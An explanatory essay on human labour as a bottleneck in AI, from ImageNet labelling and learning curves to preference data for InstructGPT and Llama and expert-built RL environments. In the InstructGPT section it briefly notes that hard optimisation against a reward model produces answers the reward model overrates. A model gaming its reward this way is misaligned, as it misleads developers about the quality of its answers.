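# Data labelling and skilled machine-learning labour as bottlenecks on AI progress

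## What are the two labour constraints?

Building an AI system takes computing power, data and human work, and two kinds of that work have proved hard to speed up. One is data labelling, in which people give the right answer for each example, show a model how to do a task, or judge what it has done. The other is skilled machine-learning engineering, in which people train a model, work out what went wrong, change something and train it again. People have disagreed since before today's chatbots about whether a shortage of either holds back AI progress. Optimists expect both constraints to ease, while sceptics expect them to persist or return in another form.

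### Learning from labelled examples

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained the basic procedure of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, using the example of a program that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. Its developers collect a large set of such pictures and label each with the correct answer. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. For a picture of a dog, the untrained network might give scores of 0.5 for "car", 0.3 for "pet" and 0.1 each for "house" and "person". The label is "pet", so the network is wrong, and a formula measures how far its scores are from the right ones. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats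 this with a few pictures at a time until the average error stops falling. Finally, the developers test the network on pictures not used in training.

In 2015 a typical supervised learning system could have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples, and somebody had to supply the labels. An annotator is a person who makes labels, ratings or demonstrations for training. Human data is everything that developers pay people to make for training, including tasks, scoring guides and graders. A grader is the test, program or model that scores an attempt at a task.

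A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, it takes in enormous amounts of text and predicts each next word. The word that actually follows serves as the answer, so the training program can calculate the error without anyone labelling the text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Annotators contribute to post-training, the later stages that shape what the model does. They write answers for the model to imitate and rank its own answers, as the campaign group Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored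 well. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "highly labour-intensive" and only "moderately compute-intensive". According to the report, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more pre-training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The stage that uses the most human work has therefore become more important.

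### Between two training runs

Engineers have to set certain numbers, called hyperparameters, before training starts, because the training procedure never adjusts them. The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the weights. If it is too high, the corrections overshoot and the error may rise, and if it is too low, the run wastes weeks of computing time. Other hyperparameters set the size of the network or the number of examples it processes at once. Engineers find workable values for a new model largely by trial and error.

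Between training runs, an engineer checks the record of the model's error over time for the point where it jumped or stopped falling, and reads samples of the model's bad answers. The cause may be the learning rate, a batch of duplicated text, a bug in the code that spreads the calculation over thousands of chips, or a grader that gives good marks to wrong answers. These problems can produce similar symptoms. The engineer picks a likely cause, changes only that, trains again (usually a smaller version of the model, since a full run is slow and expensive) and compares the two results. This cycle of changing hyperparameters, data mix or design, then retraining and comparing, is called tuning. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets its specification.

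The US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* of January 2025 estimates that labour makes up 29 to 49 per cent of total costs at companies that train the most advanced models. The report counts data curation, model and algorithm design, fine-tuning and deployment as AI software work.

Before deep learning, specialists spent decades writing rules by hand to turn raw pixels into features a program could classify, such as edges and textures. A deep network learns these features from the data. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes from the method because it "requires very little engineering by hand". They were right about the features, but engineers still had to tune the networks, and tuning became a skilled trade.

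### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng started ImageNet, the image dataset that made labels famous, at Princeton University in 2007. Deng and colleagues (2009) aimed for about 50 million cleanly labelled images, with 500 to 1,000 for each concept in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They wrote that traditional ways of collecting data could no longer produce a dataset of that size.

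The ImageNet team found candidate pictures by querying several image search engines with each concept's synonyms, and again in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Checking the pictures was harder. Li and Deng (2017), in a set of retrospective slides called *Where have we been?*, assumed 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people to check every picture, and a rate of two pictures a second. One person working without a break would need 600 million seconds, or about 19 years. The team first planned to use undergraduates, and then to have software share the sorting. Li and Deng objected to using software because a data set made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time, and it takes one made by people to lift algorithms above that level. The third plan was to use Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon ran from 2005 to 2026, on which anyone could take on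 small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, some 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled pictures for ImageNet.

Slides by the ImageNet (2010) team show a simple instruction, "Click on the good images", above a set of pictures. Workers still made mistakes, because words are ambiguous and some workers did not read the definition. One WordNet sense of "keyboard", for example, is a rack of hooks for keys. So the team added links to Wikipedia and a quiz on the definition. The collection grew from zero images in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010.

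Because workers make mistakes and disagree, the ImageNet team needed more than one vote on each picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the voting system. For each concept, the team first asked at least ten workers about every picture in a sample. It used those votes to calculate how much agreement a picture of that kind needed, then gathered votes on the remaining pictures only until they reached that threshold. A good consensus might require five workers for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat. When the researchers later checked 1,500 images by hand, they found five errors, a precision of 99.7 per cent. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts this labour as "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri.

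From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition on part of the collection, covering 1,000 kinds of object. From 2012 it provided 1,281,167 training images. PASCAL VOC, a well-known earlier contest, had 20 kinds and 19,737 images in 2010. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large deep network. Its error rate, the share of pictures for which its five guesses did not include the right answer, was 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used older methods. A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks, and by 2017, when the series ended, the winning error rate had fallen to about a tenth of its 2010 level.

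The Toronto team also depended on an efficient program for graphics chips, so its 2012 result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels from that of the hardware. Li and Deng's account of the breakthrough lists neural networks and graphics chips as well as data. Labels still seemed to be what had been missing, because the procedure for training such networks had been widely understood since the mid-1980s, while a large labelled collection was new. By 2017 other researchers had also found that performance on vision tasks kept rising with each tenfold increase in training data. Li and Deng quoted Alexander Wissner-Gross, who had suggested in 2016 that data sets, not algorithms, might be the main limit on progress towards human-level AI.

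### When a shortage matters

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage keeps extra amounts of the other inputs from helping much. In 2007, ImageNet's bottleneck was the labour of checking pictures. Search engines could supply hundreds of millions of pictures, but the data set could not grow without people to check them.

Economists call two inputs complements when each is more useful with the other. Images and labellers are complements, as are chips and engineers who know what to run on them. Inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as labelling software can replace a labeller. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, at a point economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An input can therefore be expensive without being a bottleneck. If developers can buy enough of it, or do nearly as well with something else, progress continues at a higher cost. Bottlenecks also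 shift: once ImageNet was labelled, researchers next needed a method and enough computing power to use the labels.

### The optimists' claims

The case that both constraints will ease rests on five claims, which are largely independent of one another.

1. Models can learn most of what they need from data that nobody labelled.
2. Machines can make the labels. Software can propose a label for a person to correct, generate artificial scenes whose contents it already has on record, or let a strong model write examples for a weaker one.
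3. Search programs can do the tuning, by trying many settings and keeping the best.
4. The supply of engineers will grow, because high pay draws in students and people from neighbouring fields.
5. AI systems will do the engineering themselves, from writing the training code to interpreting the results.

Learning without labels helped revive interest in deep networks around 2006, when researchers first trained a network to reconstruct unlabelled inputs and then trained it on a few labelled ones. In 2015 LeCun and colleagues reported that the first step was necessary only for small data sets. Where labelled collections as large as ImageNet were available, training on labels worked better. Researchers later returned to the idea on an enormous scale in the pre-training of language models.

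Machine-made labels were already on sale in 2020. The labelling company Scale AI generated some labels with its own software and had people check them (Fortune, 2020). A customer who wanted to detect cars in videos might even reuse a detector that Scale had already built. The newsletter item *Selling Shovels to Data Miners* lists some firms that sold synthetic data for self-driving cars and others that sold "optimization", so companies were building businesses on early versions of the second and third claims before language models took over the field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, artificial data now makes post-training less labour-intensive. The report also notes that distillation, which trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model, cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. Li and Deng had given up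 on machine labelling for much the same reason.

Early figures on the supply of engineers are mixed. American universities awarded more than twice as many AI-relevant bachelor's degrees in 2022 as in 2010. But from 2015 to 2022, postings for AI software jobs grew by 31.7 per cent a year, while relevant bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2 per cent and doctorates by 2.9 per cent. The Council of Economic Advisers warns that postings and degrees are not directly comparable, and that workers also come from other industries and from abroad. Developers have built AI agents, which are programs that plan and use tools with little supervision, for both software engineering and research, but the fifth claim requires agents that can take over the whole cycle of diagnosis and retraining.

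### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer all five claims by arguing that easing one kind of work creates demand for a harder kind. Once a model can name the objects in a photograph, nobody pays much for that label, and the developer moves on to tasks that fewer people can judge. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, an essay on a personal site, argues that the old market for drawing boxes and transcribing audio still exists but matters less. The valuable work, on this account, is turning a model's weakness into a task, writing the scoring guide, finding qualified contributors and deciding whether an answer is correct or merely fluent. A press article on the website of the labelling company iMerit describes medical experts in Kazakhstan teaching models to spot early lung cancer, and linguists who earn $65 an hour improving models in languages other than English. Both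 sources are weak, since one is a personal essay and the other was chosen for display by a company that sells such work, but their examples are fairly concrete. The same argument applies to engineering, because a team that no longer has to tune small models by hand will attempt larger ones, which fail in new ways.

The reply alone does not establish a bottleneck, because the harder work may still cost little relative to everything else, or a few hundred specialists may be able to do all of it. The sceptic must also show that the new work is slow or scarce enough to keep extra computing power from helping. The optimist, in turn, needs evidence about the tasks that come next, which cheap labels for tasks that models have already mastered do not provide.

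### The dispute in 2019

Before large language models, the argument was mostly about labels and companies that wanted to use AI. In October 2019 The Economist's *Data-labelling startups want to help improve corporate AI* reported that only one in five companies aware of machine learning's potential had built it into their core business, partly because good training data was scarce. An industry had grown up to supply labels, and one venture capitalist thought its market might triple to $5bn by 2023. Most of the work went to low-wage countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines. A Pakistani software engineer had earned $200 for sorting 4,500 images by the sport they showed, or about 4.4 cents an image. At that rate, the $65 for an hour of the linguist's time would have bought about 1,460 labels.

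The Economist's coverage already included both sides of the later dispute. Remote workers made errors, so start-ups wanted to remove people from the process step by step. At Scale AI, algorithms labelled each picture first and people checked the result, which reduced the labour per picture. AI.Reverie replaced human labellers with video-game techniques that built scenes with labels included, such as heavy fog and underwater views that are hard to find in real data. The Economist thought unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without human labels, might threaten the industry in the longer run. Manu Sharma said that it remained "primarily an academic pursuit", but he headed Labelbox, which sold labelling tools and so had an interest in the answer.

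Within a few years that judgement was out of date, because learning from unlabelled text had become the first stage in building every leading language model. Developers still needed annotators after that stage to show the models what a good answer was.

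## How does the labour grow with accuracy and with the number of tasks?

Developers need more labels to make a system more accurate, and new labels to give it a new kind of task. Accuracy rises with the number of labels along a fairly regular curve, which researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu measured in 2017. The labour needed for each new kind of task depends on how much one project can reuse from another, and general pre-trained models have let developers reuse a good deal more since 2017.

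### The learning curve

A model makes fewer mistakes as its developers add training examples, but each improvement takes more examples than the one before. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, described the relationship with a short formula:

error = a × n^(−b)

In the formula error = a × n^(−b), n is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the problem and the design of the model, and b determines how quickly the error falls as n grows. If m is the number of examples needed to halve the error, then a × m^(−b) is half of a × n^(−b). This gives (m/n)^b = 2, so m/n = 2^(1/b). Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many labels if b is 0.5, about 10 times as many if b is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as many if b is 0.1.

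When b = 0.3, halving a system's error rate takes about ten times as many labels. A system that gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong after training on 10,000 labels needs about 100,000 to get 10 per cent wrong, a million to get 5 per cent wrong and ten million to get 2.5 per cent wrong.

Theory had suggested steeper curves. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that for simple models the error typically falls with n^(−1) or n^(−1/2), so doubling or quadrupling the data would halve it. The Baidu team checked this on real problems by cutting each training set into portions, starting from a fraction of a per cent and roughly doubling each time. They looked for the model size that did best on each portion and tested every model on the same held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

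| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | 0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Turning speech into text | 0.299 | about 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | about 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | over 35,000 times as much |

The last row uses a different measure of error, so it is only loosely comparable with the others. Word prediction still has by far the flattest curve, but it is the only task here that needs no annotators. People have to label pictures and transcribe speech.

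The formula holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image models did little better than guessing. With very large datasets, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off above zero, partly because some labels are wrong, though they had seen this only in toy problems.

Better designs lowered a but left b almost unchanged. At b = 0.3, a design that halves a needs only a tenth of the labels to reach any given accuracy, but halving the error from there still takes ten times as many labels. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over labels, because a better method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for today's accuracy while higher accuracy still requires many more.

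The Baidu team trained its models from scratch, but developers now usually start from a pre-trained model, and extra labels may then matter less. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, pre-trained an image model on 500 ImageNet categories and then trained it further under 80 combinations of task difficulty, model size and number of labelled pictures. They fitted a formula to the results and used it to estimate how much human work the model could replace. For a task with 500 categories and 25,000 labelled pictures, 1 per cent more pictures raised the estimate by about 0.02 per cent, while 1 per cent more training steps raised it by about 0.5 per cent. A developer in that position would do better to spend money on computing time before labels. However, the categories used in the further training also came from ImageNet, so the model had already learned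 from very similar pictures. A factory's photographs of its own parts could be a harder test.

### The cost of a dataset

The number of labels is only one part of the cost:

cost = items × hours per item × annotators per item × hourly wage

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports how long it took to label a collection of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. The pictures come from video filmed from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. For the most detailed part of the collection, annotators outlined every object in 5,000 pictures and gave each region a category such as road, building or car. Labelling and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per picture on average. The total was at least 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

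The Cityscapes team did not publish a wage, but at an assumed $15 an hour, the work would have cost about $112,500, or $22.50 a picture. ImageNet's planners had assumed that a worker could check two pictures a second, or 10,800 pictures in the time it took to label one street scene. The price of a label depends heavily on how much detail the developer wants.

Annotators also labelled 20,000 other Cityscapes pictures roughly, in under 7 minutes each. At the same assumed wage, this larger set would have cost at most $35,000. On pictures labelled both ways, the rough and fine labels agreed on 97 per cent of the pixels that had a rough label. But the rough labels left about a third of each picture unlabelled and gave little detail about the edges of objects. Most of the 1.5 hours therefore went on small regions and exact boundaries. If b were 0.3, halving a model's error with more fine labels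 would require a set of about 50,000 pictures, which would take 75,000 hours to label and cost over $1.1m.

Software that does part of the outlining has since reduced these times for common street scenes, according to the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023). For another street collection, *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled objects in a three-dimensional scene instead of drawing them in every picture. They needed about 3 hours for a batch of 240 video frames, or 45 seconds a frame. At that speed, 5,000 frames would take 62.5 hours. A model would probably learn less from them than from the 5,000 Cityscapes pictures, though, because neighbouring frames show much the same street and the Cityscapes team picked its pictures by hand for variety.

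### Rare cases, disagreement and wrong labels

Covering rare cases increases the number of items people have to go through. The Cityscapes team defined 30 categories but dropped the rarest from its benchmark, which left 19. It also did not film in heavy rain or snow. The maker of a self-driving car cannot leave out rare objects or bad weather. If an object appears in one picture in a thousand, someone has to search about a million pictures to find a thousand examples of it, unless software can narrow the search.

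Labels from common conditions help only partly with unusual ones. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 4.5 percentage points higher on pictures taken in cold weather than on the whole test set, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy days. Training the network specifically for cold or warm weather improved its results in that weather but not on the full mix.

When annotators disagree, each item needs more of them. Two people independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes pictures in fine detail, and 96 per cent of the pixels received the same label. Agreement rose to 98 per cent after the researchers removed regions that either person had marked as unclear. Both people were trained, worked in-house and labelled visible objects, so these figures are close to the best case. A second annotator for every picture would have doubled the work to 15,000 hours, and a third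 to settle disagreements would have brought it to 22,500.

Even several votes per picture do not remove all the mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of pictures, text and sound, mainly in the test sets used to measure a model's accuracy. A model predicted the label of each item without having trained on that item. Software then flagged the items where the prediction disagreed most strongly with the existing label, and five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each of these. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

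About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate across the ten collections was at least 3.3 per cent, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or nearly 6 per cent, failed the check. The ImageNet team's own check had found only five errors in 1,500 pictures, or about 0.3 per cent. Part of the gap depends on what counts as an error. In 597 of the 2,916 cases most workers saw both the old label and the software's suggestion in the picture, and in 598 they reached no majority. But in 1,428 cases most workers preferred the suggestion, which alone gives an error rate of 2.9 per cent.

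The software greatly reduced the labour needed for this check. Workers gave 27,200 judgements on 5,440 flagged pictures, whereas five judgements on every picture would have required 250,000. But the workers never saw the wrong labels that the software missed, so the true error rates may be higher.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's test labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared, though it might have if there had been more errors. They calculated that ResNet-18, a small network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled test pictures rose by 6 per cent. Larger networks are better at learning the annotators' habitual mistakes, which raises their scores on a test that contains the same mistakes.

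Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If 3 per cent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97 per cent, and the test cannot show whether another model with that score is as good. Accurate systems also need longer tests. Observing 20 failures, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, takes about 200 test cases if a system fails one time in ten and about 20,000 if it fails one time in a thousand. Someone has to establish the right answer to each case. Pre-training can reduce the number of labels a model needs to learn a task, but it does not reduce the number of cases needed to test it.

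### A fixed cost for every application

A company that wants to use machine learning for a new task has to collect examples of its own work and pay engineers to build the system and connect it to the rest of the business. It must also keep paying to maintain the system, because the model's accuracy falls as products and conditions change unless someone retrains it. Much of this cost is the same whether the system replaces one hour of work a day or a thousand.

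*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led study, gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone off makes up about 6 per cent of their work, so a camera and a model that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that such a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, ignoring interest, it would cost about $3m and save $70,000. More than 40 such bakeries would have to share it for it to pay for itself, even if data and computing were free.

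Almost all of that $1,765,000 is pay for skilled labour. It covers six months' work by six engineers from IBM at $40,000 a month each, four engineers from the client company for most of their time, and a few hours a week from someone who knows the job. So skilled engineering is a bottleneck for small applications as well as for the largest models, although small applications need a different kind of engineer.

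To see how common the bakery's problem is, Svanberg and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations for tasks that a computer could in principle do by analysing images. They found 414 in American businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew each job how often a worker could be wrong and still count as qualified. They used the answers and a learning curve of the kind described above to calculate how much data a model would need to match that worker, then added the costs of computing, engineering and maintenance. Finally, they compared the total cost over five years with the wages each firm would save.

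Visual tasks of this kind account for 1.6 per cent of pay in these businesses, and automation would be worthwhile for only 23 per cent of that amount. The result depended mostly on scale. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and a firm the size of Walmart less than 15 per cent. A "bare-bones" scenario assumed free data, free computing and two part-time engineers, who would cost $165,000 at the start and about $123,000 a year afterwards. The share worth automating rose to 49 per cent, so for about half of the work even a small engineering team would cost more than the workers it replaced.

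These figures are rough. The engineering cost comes from a single demand-forecasting project that did not involve pictures. About 40 per cent of the tasks need an accuracy above 95 per cent, where the researchers had no data and had to extend their curve. The main conclusion is more reliable than the exact percentage, because changing the cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, never raised the share above 33 per cent.

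The study also assumed that a system had to be as accurate as a worker. Li and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, dropped this assumption in 2026. In their model a firm can accept lower accuracy and leave the uncertain cases to people, which avoids the most expensive gains in accuracy. They found that a single firm could profitably automate 10.8 per cent of pay for visual tasks, with 8.4 percentage points coming from systems that do only part of a task. The two studies calculate the share differently, so the drop from 23 per cent to 10.8 per cent is not a trend. The later study also reuses the 2024 figures for data and engineering, so it cannot show whether building a system has become cheaper.

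Both studies assume that the data work goes roughly to plan. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States, for uses such as detecting cancer, preventing poaching and deciding on loans. The Google researchers described data as the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" part of AI. They coined the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that causes further problems later in a project. For example, engineers might train a system on pictures from one camera while the clinic photographs patients with another, and nobody may notice until the finished system fails. According to a set of reading notes on the study, *Sambasivan et al. 2021 — Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, 92 per cent of those interviewed had been through at least one cascade.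 That figure comes from 53 people in demanding fields, so it is not a rate for AI projects in general.

Data work also involves a lot of coordination. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* lists collectors, annotators and developers, and often database, legal and licensing teams. Even a small application may need most of them, which adds to its fixed cost.

### One model for many uses

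The fixed cost matters less when many users share it. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if one system could do a task for the whole American economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88 per cent of visual-task pay, compared with 23 per cent when each firm builds its own. In Li and colleagues' model, the share rises from 10.8 per cent for single firms to 96.7 per cent when all firms in an industry group use one system, and to 99.6 per cent when the whole economy does.

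General pre-trained models allow some of this sharing. Their developer pays once for the pre-training, and each user pays only for the remaining adaptation. On the MIT figures, if a better general model let a firm replace the full engineering project with the bare-bones one, the initial cost would fall from $1,765,000 to $165,000. A hundred such firms would save $160m in total, and could pay up to that much between them for the better model without losing money.

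Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would achieve the full savings soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and selling one system to thousands of firms is slow. Firms may also refuse to share the data such a system would need. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and no maker of a general model would have had labelled pictures of those parts. They also expected rising training costs to slow progress in general models. That argument looks weaker now, since general models have kept improving quickly, but the point about private data does not depend on it.

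Language models have spread the cost over more uses than image models did. As Svanberg and colleagues noted, language skills carry over more easily from one setting to another, and many firms already have large stores of customer messages and internal documents. A firm that wants to summarise ordinary letters may now need no training data of its own, whereas in 2019 it would probably have had to collect and label a set of letters.

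Firms still pay to teach a model how they work and to test whether it has learned. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes companies that further train freely available models for their own use. Foody runs Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and assess AI systems. He argues that a general model doesn't know how a professional task is done or how a particular company does it by its own rules and quality standards. Mercor therefore sells tests built from a company's actual work and practice versions of business software for training models. Foody has an obvious interest in describing this need as universal, but the lack of company-specific knowledge closely resembles the parts manufacturer's problem two years earlier.

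Suppose a law firm wants 200 test cases, each of which takes two lawyers two hours to write and check, at $150 an hour per lawyer. With these assumed figures, the dataset formula gives a total of $120,000, slightly more than the estimate for all 5,000 finely labelled street scenes in Cityscapes. The law firm needs far fewer items, but each takes longer and needs more people, and their labour costs more per hour. A second law firm with different rules would need to write many of its own cases, even if it used the same model.

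## What do people supply to the training of frontier models today?

The law firm's test cases resemble the work that developers of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, now buy in large quantities. In 2022 annotators mostly wrote short answers and ranked answers written by a model. By 2026 lawyers, doctors and programmers were building practice tasks for models, with files to read, software to use and a way to grade the result.

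### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 after pre-training alone, and it often failed to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used human data to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. It chose them with a screening test that compared their judgements with those of its researchers.

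The contractors began by writing demonstrations, which are good answers for the model to imitate. The training set held 12,725 of them. Customers supplied 1,430 of the prompts, or requests to the model, and the contractors wrote the rest. Half of the answers to the contractors' own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers also made several examples from one instruction by varying the sample questions that went with it, so the contractors wrote fewer separate instructions than the total suggests.

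The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,207 prompts, from best to worst. Ranking k answers gives k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The set therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other:

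probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = A's score − B's score

The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, about 73 per cent if A leads by 1, and about 88 per cent if A leads by 2.

In the last stage, the model answered 31,144 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers, so nobody had to read them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations. The penalty was needed because optimising too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model rates higher than they deserve.

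Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the work of about 40 people improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. The contractors were judging a model trained on their own preferences, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data judged the answers similarly. Two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73 per cent of the time.

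Meta used far more comparisons a year later. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team set aside millions of ready-made demonstrations from outside sources and got better results from a smaller, cleaner set, which grew to 27,540. The team examined 180 examples closely and found that the model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so Meta moved most of the annotators' effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

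For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and recorded whether it was significantly, clearly, slightly or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way. Meta's appendix on annotators gives no head count. Candidates for the job took four tests, including a timed one in grammar, reading and writing. In another, they had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 judgements. Content managers then read the annotations and approved, corrected or rejected them.

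Annotators delivered the comparisons in weekly batches because old ones went out of date. As the model improved, it gave answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores became less reliable. Meta had to collect new comparisons on the latest version before each round of training. The comparisons were most useful when one answer was plainly worse. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 81 per cent of pairs in which they found one answer significantly better, but on only 55 per cent of pairs they could barely separate, which is little better than chance. A good model produces many such close pairs.

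*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of new comparisons and demonstrations. Unlike with Llama 2, annotators sometimes rewrote the better answer, which gave the reward model three versions to rank instead of two. The prompts and answers were also longer, which the Meta team took as a sign that the tasks were more complex.

### Scoring guides and expert answers

A preference between two long answers doesn't show which part of the worse one was wrong. People also find it hard to choose reliably between two tax returns or legal memos. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning (RL) with tasks that a grader can check. Mathematics and programming came first, because a program can compare a final answer with a known one or run tests on code.

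For most other work, professionals write a scoring guide, called a rubric, and a language model uses it to grade each attempt. A rubric for a legal memo might give separate points for finding the right clause, applying the cap on damages and mentioning an exception. The separate points show where a model fails. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Kourabi (2025) note that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a test of medical answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested models against rubrics written by experts. The strongest model met every requirement on only 40.4 per cent of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5 per cent.

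Developers still buy demonstrations. In 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI, from companies that build RL environments, leading AI developers, and newer, smaller developers. One interviewee saw growing demand for demonstrations that teach a model to alternate between reasoning and using tools. A developer can train on a single good demonstration, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. Demonstrations are therefore useful when an expert can do a job well but nobody can write a reliable grader for it.

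One contractor may now do several of these jobs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify how to score attempts and sometimes grade them. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor alone places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. That equals about 4,800 people working full time, though the hours are the company's own figure.

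### Simulated workplaces

An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks, including the files and actions available to the model. It may be a copy of a software project with tools for editing and running the code, or a copy of a travel booking website with invented listings. Scale AI says that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments.

Foody describes a legal environment that Mercor built with lawyers from top firms. The lawyers wrote up a scenario from a project they had worked on and outlined all the messages, emails and files that such a project would produce. AI models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. A model then had to search this material to answer questions such as how much one shipping company could owe under a particular law.

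The best evidence that such environments work comes from companies that sell them. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer-support company, built by the data supplier Surge AI, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 entities. After one pass through the environment's training tasks, the Chinese model GLM 4.6 completed 36.76 per cent of a separate set of tasks, up from 25.37 per cent. Foody reports that training on 1,800 professional tasks raised the corporate law score of a later version of the model from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. If each task took ten hours of expert time, a figure he uses as an example, the set would have taken 18,000 hours, more than twice as long as the fine Cityscapes labels.

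### One spreadsheet task

Suppose a developer wants a model to prepare sales summaries. An accountant writes a prompt for a table of 2025 revenue by region, in euros and after refunds, based on a file of 4,000 sales. She makes the file realistic by including duplicate rows, sales in dollars and pounds, and refunds that came months after the sale. She also has to specify in the prompt any choice that would change the totals, such as which exchange rates to use.

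Software engineers supply a copy of a spreadsheet program that the model can operate. A company's live software would be unsuitable because each of the model's attempts at a task must start from the same state, and thousands may run at once. The copy must behave like the original, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Once the spreadsheet copy works, the developer can reuse it for hundreds of tasks.

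The accountant does the job herself and saves her table as the reference solution. A programmer then writes a grader that opens the model's file, compares each region's total with hers and checks that the original sales figures are unchanged. If the prompt also asks for a short note on how the model treated refunds, the accountant writes a scoring guide for the note.

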